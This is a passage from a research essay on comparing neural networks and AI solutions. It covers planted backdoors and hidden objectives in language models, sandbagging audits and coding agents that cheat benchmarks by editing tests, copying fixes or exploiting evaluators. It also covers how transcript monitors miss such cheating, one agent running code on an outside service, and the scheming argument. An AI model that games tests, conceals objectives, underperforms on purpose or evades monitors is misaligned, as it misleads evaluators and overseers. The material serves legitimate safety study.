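Across the 600 transformers, Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. A score of 0.43 means that models were closer to their own variants about 78.5% of the time, and a score of 0.01 means that they were closer about 99.5% of the time.

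The 0.43 average probably overstates how similar the sorting algorithms look. Sun and Toneva describe it as the average of a four-by-four block, which would include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If these four self-comparisons scored close to 1, the other twelve scores would average about 0.24.

This is good evidence that Congruity detects shared intermediate results. All four sorting algorithms produce a sorted list partway through, and a linear map can easily turn the descending list of algorithm 2 into an ascending one. However, the transformers were trained to hold those intermediate results, so the test may be easier than comparing networks that found their own procedures.

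Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could serve as a graded measure of broad differences, but it can't give a count of distinct solutions until someone chooses a threshold. If every pair of different sorting algorithms scored 0.24, a threshold of 0.2 would make them one solution and a threshold of 0.3 would make them four. Real scores vary from pair to pair, so the matches might also lack transitivity, with A matching B and B matching C but A not matching C. Sun and Toneva also apply a significance test, but this still involves choosing a cutoff, because the number of samples affects the smallest difference the test can detect.

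A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. In a separate experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts the next token of ordinary text with how it labels a new word's part of speech after seeing examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". The score over all tokens, the control, was 0.48. This was higher than the score between the sorting algorithms, though few people would say that predicting text in general and labelling parts of speech are the same algorithm.

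Differences within that experiment are more informative. Closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher than the control, with a medium effect size, but articles and prepositions did not. This fits the expectation that predicting closing marks depends mostly on grammar.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also tested Congruity on language models not built to run a particular algorithm. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of different sizes share another circuit.

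The team made ten variants of each model by changing only attention heads outside the known circuit. They replaced the output of those heads with what it would have been if the two names had been swapped. Using 200 sentences, they found an average Congruity of 0.13 between the two families. The averages within families were 0.73 and 0.92, though Sun and Toneva don't specify which family had which average.

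Pythia-160M scored unusually high with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain this, but suggest the heads that copy the name into the answer may have similar representations.

The averages match the earlier circuit studies, but they are weaker evidence than the permutation results. Models in one family share a circuit, a general design and most of their training data, and any of these could make their activations similar. A more convincing test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same algorithm.

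If the method works on such models, it could save a lot of effort. Sun and Toneva point out that Pythia-2.8B counts as equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so researchers could study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger one.

### What the method takes for granted

Congruity depends on knowing which parts of a model are unimportant. Sun and Toneva argue that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because one can test parts individually. But if two parts can each do the same job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Changing both at once could then produce a variant that no longer runs the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks had this kind of redundancy.

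The choice of parts also sets the level of description. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this level depends entirely on which changes the user makes. A user who changes only a few unused heads compares the models in fine detail, while one who also rewrites how a transformer sorts, preserving only the sorted list, would be closer to comparing strategies. With congruity, the user doesn't have to write down an algorithm but still has to decide which differences to ignore.

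The linear comparison needs relatively few samples, but Sun and Toneva accept that it may describe some representations poorly. They argue that transforming the activations first could allow for more complex relationships. Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, since a sufficiently flexible transformation could make almost any two models match.

The paper's theorems provide little extra assurance. One gives an upper bound on how far apart two interpretations are, but the bound includes the spread of each set of implementations, which Sun and Toneva deliberately made large in the permutation experiment. The lower bound is

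ε ≥ (d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (K + 1)

where ε is how far apart the interpretations are, d is the distance between the two models' representations, Δ limits how much their outputs differ, and K is a non-negative constant. Each δ measures how well a model's hidden layers and its output can be recovered from each other by linear maps. But a lemma in the appendix shows that, under the same conditions, d is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, and it can't show that two interpretations differ.

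The evidence for Congruity comes mainly from experiments with small tasks, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Congruity can only compare activations on the inputs it is given, so a part of the model that acts only on other inputs looks unimportant. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a measure that compares weights instead.

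## Models trained to hide a second behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of the rules that an ordinary network follows, so it is hard to measure how often Congruity or any other comparison misses a mechanism that acts only on unusual inputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a second behaviour in some models. They then know which models have it and can check whether a criterion groups them with models that don't.

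Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hid a second behaviour in a small network that classifies photographs of house-number digits. After ordinary training, they trained it further with a small mark added to some of the images, and labelled every marked image 9, whatever digit it showed. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of marked images. Its accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing, so the change could not be detected from its test score.

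The team compared copies of the network from before and after the change, and summarised each measure of similarity with a contrast score:

Δ = (average similarity of copies from the same period) − (average similarity of copies from different periods)

If two copies from the same period have an average similarity of 0.9 and two from different periods have 0.6, then Δ is 0.3. If a measure doesn't register the planted behaviour at all, Δ is close to zero. These were the results:

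| What the measure compares | Δ |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on unmarked images | 0.09 |
| Behaviour on marked images | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The functional criterion makes a merging error if it compares the two models only on unmarked images, because it counts them as the same solution. The difference is obvious on marked images, but only someone who already knows about the mark can make that comparison. Tensor similarity uses only the weights, so it detects the change without any images. Restricting the calculation to the weights behind the score for 9 (a "slice") makes the change clearer and shows which answer it affects.

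The gap between 0.15 and 0.24 is weak evidence that tensor similarity beats raw weights, because Δ doesn't account for how much each measure varies within a period. The result for digit 9 in a related experiment is more convincing. The team removed the digit 9 from the training data and later restored it. The slice for 9 changed each time, but stayed much the same when they continued training on the same data.

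All of these comparisons need a copy of the network from before the change, and calculating Δ also requires knowing when the change happened. Someone who receives only the finished network has neither.

### From weights to a polynomial

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues set three requirements for a measure of similarity between networks. It should depend on the networks and not on a sample of data, ignore weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and be efficient to compute for large networks. They argue that no measure seems to meet all three for the usual architectures. This fits the known difficulty of proving two ReLU networks equivalent.

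They therefore use networks built from multiplicative layers. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and each of the layer's outputs is a weighted sum of these products. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients that come directly from the weights.

Two small networks with inputs x and y illustrate the comparison. Both compute x² − y². Network U has one unit, which multiplies x + y by x − y. Network V calculates x·x and y·y in two separate units and subtracts the second result from the first.

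1. Multiply out the products and list the coefficients of x·x, x·y, y·x and y·y. For U they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and for V they are 1, 0, 0 and −1.
2. Replace the coefficients of x·y and y·x with their average, because the order of multiplication makes no difference to the output. This step is called symmetrisation, and it changes U's list to 1, 0, 0 and −1.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. It was 0.71 before symmetrisation and is now 1.

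In their experiments, the team uses a version of step 3 that has a direct interpretation in terms of behaviour. Suppose x and y are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. For two polynomials f and g of this kind, the average of f·g over all such inputs is

2 × (sum of products of matching coefficients) + (sum of f's coefficients for squares) × (sum of g's coefficients for squares).

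For x² − y² and x², this gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. Comparing each polynomial with itself gives 4 and 3, so their similarity is 2/√(4 × 3) ≈ 0.58. Running both networks on a huge number of random inputs and comparing their outputs would give the same figure, but the formula uses only the weights.

### A functional criterion calculated from weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that tensor similarity equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Tensor similarity therefore applies the functional criterion to all inputs at once but ignores overall scale, so a network that returns a price in dollars counts as the same as one that returns it in cents.

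Tensor similarity can't distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function. U multiplies once and V squares twice, but their similarity is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that the measure verifies whether two networks execute "identical internal logic", which seems too strong. The measure wouldn't help determine whether two networks that compute the same function use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

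The guarantee is also weaker for deeper networks. Symmetrising all the coefficients of a deep network takes too much computation, so the team symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose one network squares x and y in its first layer and multiplies the squares in its second, while another multiplies x by y first and then squares the result. Both compute x²y², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0 because no first-layer unit in one network resembles any first-layer unit in the other. This error doesn't affect the digit classifier, which has only one multiplicative layer.

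A similarity slightly below 1 is hard to interpret. Suppose a network adds up 100 products, each of a different pair of pixels, and a second network does the same but reverses the sign of one product. Their similarity is 0.98, yet they give opposite outputs for an image in which only that pair of pixels is nonzero. With any threshold below 0.98, they would count as the same solution. This matters for planted behaviour, which may involve only a few pixels.

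Differences on random inputs can also be irrelevant. The team trained a multiplicative network to add modulo 113 and found that the similarity between successive copies, measured on Gaussian noise, kept changing after the network had begun to answer all the held-out questions correctly. Someone interested only in those answers would count all the copies from then on as one solution. Gaussian noise doesn't encode any question, so a change in how the network responds to it may have no practical effect.

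The method's main limitation is that it doesn't apply to most current networks, because ReLU units and softmax, the function that standard transformers use to distribute attention, are not polynomials. The largest network in the experiments was a two-layer language model. Riggs (2026), a co-author of the tensor similarity paper, gives a personal estimate in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that transformers of the required kind perform between 15% worse and 10% better than standard ones. If the estimate holds for large models, developers could adopt such architectures with at most a modest loss of performance, but they would have to do so before training.

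### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. The objective involved exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate (*Diff Mining*, 2026). They also trained the model to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated without knowing the objective found it.

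A model with this objective could give the same answers about recipes as one that has only learned a habit of adding chocolate. The two might differ if each learned that reward models prefer some other feature, since only the first has an objective that favours adding it. Counting them as the same solution would be a merging error when the aim is to predict what a model will do next, so auditors have to look for whatever connects the odd behaviours they find.

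Asking the model directly is unreliable, even apart from its training to conceal, because a model with no hidden objective may also confess to one. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related matters to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. It falsely confessed on four of them, and said that it had a hidden objective.

Comparing models can provide better clues. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens. The words it picked out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. Such a list can help researchers decide where to look, but they still have to work out that reward models connect the two words.

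Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same audit to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. The investigator found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis, but pooling findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Internal inspection and searching the training data were the key tools. However, the team had used this audit while developing the investigator, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

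### One behaviour planted in four ways

To compare audits of many models, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method used only examples of good concealment, while the other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

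An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. This tool has a helper model write the beginnings of many texts, which the investigated model then continues outside the usual chat format.

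How the team planted a behaviour made a large difference to how well the tools worked. On models trained on documents, the text-completion tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs with either method of concealment. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The tools' average success rate was 22.2% on these models, compared with 51.3% on models trained on documents and with the simpler method. A behavioural description would group all four versions of a behaviour together, but an auditor who tested a tool on one version could be badly wrong about how well it works on another.

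One of the behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. A test without such users would show nothing unusual, and the investigator rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages instead of its own. Models with this behaviour wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test. After the simpler concealment training, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

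Tools that read or change a model's internal activity were less useful in AuditBench than in Anthropic's earlier audit. They helped with some models but never as much as the best prompting tools. The two results don't conflict, because the studies used different models and tools, and the investigator in AuditBench couldn't search the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general coding questions and missed the model's habit of writing code that works only for the tests.

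A model trained to have a behaviour may not show it clearly. *AuditBench* reports that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than Llama without that training did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 of the benchmark's models, with Qwen3-14B as a control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the lower confidence limit on its lead over the control had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If a model rarely shows its supposed behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing may be right about what the model does.

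### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the investigator isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. Its success rates therefore don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. A second team had to work out which were sandbagging.

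The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Once they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

Sandbagging models were hardest to detect when they had been trained to imitate a weaker model. A capable model that does this can give the same test answers as a weak model, so comparing answers groups the two together. Further training can separate them, because the capable model already has the ability that the weak one would have to learn. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

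Models that don't try to hide a second behaviour are easier to catch, though they may not stand out in average scores. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage their developer's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor then read some of the highest-scoring conversations and classified all five models correctly.

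Individual conversations contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but it was lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The BERT classifiers' test scores obscured the revealing cases in the same way. The most suspicious cases are more useful than the mean for finding a rare behaviour.

### When queries are not enough

More thorough questioning would help with many of these models, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a model so that no efficient method of querying both versions will find even one input on which they differ.

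The digit classifier is too simple to hide anything in this way. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of products of two pixels, so anyone who can see the scores and choose any input can recover all the coefficients with a limited number of queries. For ax² + bxy + cy², the outputs at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are a, c and a + b + c, which determine all three coefficients.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies another limit on what an attacker can hide. If a planted behaviour enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, as the response to the mark did, then the model has learned from those examples which inputs should trigger the behaviour. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process to get a detector for such inputs. However, the examples have to include inputs that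 trigger the behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't yet know the mark exists is unlikely to have any.

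## Coding agents that pass the tests without solving the task

Coding agents find unintended solutions even when nobody has planted any. In a typical benchmark, an agent edits and submits a program, a scorer runs some tests, and the run counts as solved if they pass. Under this outcome-level criterion, an agent that fixed a bug and one that only got the tests to pass have found the same solution. The jumping score in digital evolution also measured only the outcome, so it did not distinguish jumpers from falling poles.

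### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Time skilled people on a set of over a hundred software tasks, or estimate the time where no reliable measurement exists.
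2. Run the model six times on each task, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. Report h, the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating here as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies the task disallows. The result depended heavily on how METR marked the cheating runs in step 2.

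The table gives METR's three estimates, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reports them, next to the corresponding figures for an invented model. The invented model completes 95% of one-hour tasks. In every six runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes two without cheating, fails one and cheats in three.

| Cheating runs count as | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented model, success on 16-hour tasks | Invented model, horizon |
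|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 2/6 = 33% | 9 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 2/3 = 67% | 38 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | 5/6 = 83% | 450 hours |

From the first row to the last, the invented model's success rate on long tasks increases by a factor of two and a half, but its horizon increases by a factor of nearly fifty. As the curve gets flatter, it crosses 50% at a task length far beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to fit. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and both of the higher estimates for Sol exceed that limit.

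Counting cheating runs as successes groups them with honest passes, which is a merging error if the purpose is to measure ability. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, which can also be a merging error because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Discarding them assumes that they would have passed as often as the honest runs did, which is too generous if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck. It also leaves no data for a task when the model cheats in every run. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, and the interval for the estimate without those runs reaches 11,400 hours.

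If METR caught all the cheating, the first and last rules would give limits on how often the model could have passed had no shortcuts been available. In the invented example, these limits are 33% and 83%. But successful cheating that METR missed counts as success under all three rules. METR looks for cheating by flagging suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

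METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the comparison doesn't establish much.

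### Tests that no correct program can pass

METR had to find the cheating before deciding how to score it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. The researchers used a language model to make the tests of existing tasks contradict the written specification. If the specification asks for a function that doubles a number, a "one-off" version might require f(2) to be 5 instead of 4, while a "conflicting" version would require it to be both. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification over the tests, so any pass is an unintended solution and the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

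The team altered 103 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents must resolve real issues in open-source software. Each task had both versions. They tested eight models: Qwen3-Coder, three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini).

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting ones for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%), and even some of those passes may be honest. The team removed altered SWE-bench tasks that the original fix or an empty one could still pass, which was 8.8% of the one-off versions. They couldn't run this check on the puzzles because the puzzles had no standard solutions.

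Instructions had a large effect on how often the models cheated on the puzzles. Two simple prompts asked for a function that met the specification and forbade changes to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles with either prompt. A stricter prompt, which told the models to look for flawed tests and to stop and explain the problem if they found any, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

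Letting agents hand a faulty task back to a person worked better in ImpossibleBench. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one difficult task, with 20 attempts per prompt. The more effective instructions in ImpossibleBench may have worked because they also gave the agent something else to do.

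### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A high pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that most of an agent's passes on ordinary tasks are unintended, because the agent can actually solve ordinary tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs for 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one run per task for each model. It found that o4-mini had passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not work as a general fix, and o3 had passed two after looking up a newer version of the software. CAISI found no such passes for GPT-5, although GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible "one-off" tasks made from the same benchmark. The two teams used different setups, and CAISI's search may have missed some cases, but the comparison suggests that cheating rates on impossible tasks are a poor estimate of how many passes on ordinary tasks are unintended.

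The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published newer figures for cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder, the rate of cheating across five models ranged from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI calls these lower-bound estimates because its monitor may miss some attempts. One task was impossible because it had been misconfigured, and the model working on it tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert.

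Attempts are much more common than successes, so these percentages can't simply be subtracted from a model's score. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge, but none of the guesses succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, while AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. One study tested eight models and the other five, on different kinds of task, so neither result is strong evidence of a general trend.

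### Correct solutions that fail

Tests can also reject solutions that do what the task asks. In the original SWE-bench Verified, agents see a description of the problem but not the tests, which come from the software developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of them:

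- In 35.5%, the tests require details of implementation that the description doesn't specify. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, while the tests cover that bug and two others.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

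Rejecting a solution over a function name is a splitting error, because it separates two programs that both do what the description asks. The accepted and rejected programs in the second group may behave differently, but not in ways that matter for the stated task.

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may contain more.

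OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks put the number at 249 (34.1%).

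A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in only 4.1%.

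Copying may explain other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. One benchmark can therefore produce both merging and splitting errors.

### One hundred runs with both errors

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with these results:

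| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Agent did not solve it | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The reported success rate of 60% is correct, even though the tests misjudged 24 runs. The 12 merging errors exactly offset the 12 splitting errors. Correcting only one kind makes the reported rate less accurate:

| Correction | Reported success rate |
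|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Reject the 12 unintended solutions | 48% |
| Accept the 12 wrongly rejected solutions | 72% |
| Both | 60% |

Suppose a second agent also solves 60 tasks and loses 12 of them to faulty tests, but never cheats. It scores 48%, so the first agent seems better even though both solved the same number. CAISI makes this point about fairness, noting that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

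### Hiding the tests

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also lowered their scores on the original tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that the scores fell partly because agents that can't see the tests can't find out which function names they require. Hiding tests therefore reduces merging errors but can add splitting errors.

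Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their legitimate performance, but it prevented only the cheating that involves changing tests. It therefore helped more with Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way, than with models that used a wider range of methods. Hidden tests may also become known to the agent, as METR found that Sol had tried to extract information about the hidden tests for some tasks.

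### Reviewing how the agent got there

A transcript records an agent's actions and outputs, and sometimes its reasoning. Reviewers who read transcripts can group runs by how the agent passed, as well as by whether it passed. METR's standard rule relies on this kind of review.

Reading every transcript takes too long, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 5 of 498 runs contain an unintended solution, a random check of 50 runs has about a 59% chance of missing all five. Evaluators therefore use language models to decide which transcripts people should read. CAISI gives its reviewer models a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a category for anything else. The models separately flag cheating that led to a successful solution, to distinguish false passes from common but harmless attempts.

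Several teams have checked such methods against known cases:

| Method | Known cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| METR, checking unusually high scores | 5 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 5 |
| METR, early model monitor | The same 5 runs | 4 of 5 |
| METR, best monitors later in 2025 | Transcripts reviewed by people | 80–90% |
| ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Altered puzzles | 86–89% |
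| ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4 | Altered SWE-bench tasks | 57–65% |
| ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 | Altered SWE-bench tasks | 42–50% |

In the first two rows, the "known" cases are only those that at least one method found. Both methods found two, the monitor alone found two, and the score check alone found one. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4/2 = 6, which would mean that one case escaped both. But the numbers are tiny, and subtle cheating is more likely to escape both methods, so there could well have been more.

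The 80–90% detection rate comes from MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts that METR (2025) built to test monitors. It applies when a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor that catches 85% of cheating runs would flag 17 of them, along with 49 of the 980 harmless runs, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. People could easily check those 66 transcripts, but if most of the 49 were honest passes, counting every flagged run as a failure would introduce more errors than it removed.

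METR cautions that MALT contains few natural examples of concerning behaviour and that its prompted ones are often obvious. The lower detection rates on altered SWE-bench tasks are probably a better guide to how well monitors work on complex software. On those tasks, the monitors sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as a claim that code contradicting the specification was needed for compatibility with older versions. They also flagged some passes on the unaltered benchmarks, but most of the sample that Zhong and colleagues read were real cheating, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

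Asking the agent about its behaviour doesn't solve the problem. When AISI asked models afterwards about what they had done, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. METR warns that training a model against a monitor may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a fall in detected cheating would not by itself show that the cheating had stopped.

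Human reviewers still have to decide what counts as cheating. In one of METR's 2025 tasks, agents often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating but admitted that the label was debatable. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR left the task out of its list because the models might have forgotten the rule. CAISI's approach would settle the second case differently. When assessing whether a measurement is valid, CAISI considers only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This is the better rule for estimating ability, because a forbidden shortcut makes the task easier even if the model took it by mistake. Whether the model knew it was breaking the rule matters more to someone deciding how far to trust it with other work.

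### The same program by a different route

Some unintended solutions are correct programs. CAISI distinguishes grader gaming, in which an agent scores well without solving the intended task, from solution contamination, in which it uses information it wasn't supposed to have. If an agent games the grader by writing code that works only for the tests, additional tests can expose it, because the program gives wrong results on other inputs. But if it copies the developers' fix from a newer version of the software, no test can distinguish its program from one that another agent worked out alone, because the two may be identical.

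Someone who only wants the bug fixed can count the two results as the same solution, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent could fix a bug that nobody has fixed before would be making a merging error by grouping them. The evaluator can detect this error only by reading the transcript.

Even the transcript may not help if the model saw the fix during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If it had remembered the name without mentioning where it came from, a reviewer would have had much less evidence that it had seen the fix before.

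OpenAI therefore tested directly whether models remembered the tasks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each one over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. This shows that they had seen those tasks before, but not which of their passes depended on that memory.

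## Counting possible AI goals in the argument about scheming

People also use counts of different solutions to make forecasts. If many kinds of solution would score well and only a few are intended, a search may seem likely to return an unintended one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines such a forecast about advanced AI models. He calls a model scheming if it understands its training and performs well in it in order to gain power later.

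Suppose the training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which it is scored. The argument then runs:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time. Either goal gives it a reason to collect coins now, so that training doesn't change its goal.
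3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well in training.
4. Other things equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith considers uncertain because training might change the model's goal anyway. The count in step 3 also depends on which models count as the same solution. For someone who only wants to know whether a model is scheming, the paperclip schemer and the staple schemer are one solution, but the argument is persuasive only if they are counted separately.

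### The strict version and the hazy version

Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the "strict counting argument", and doubts it because it assumes that training is equally likely to return any individual model that scores well. Training may favour some kinds of model over others. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if the two cuisines are equally likely. Both figures could be far too high if Bob prefers Mexican food.

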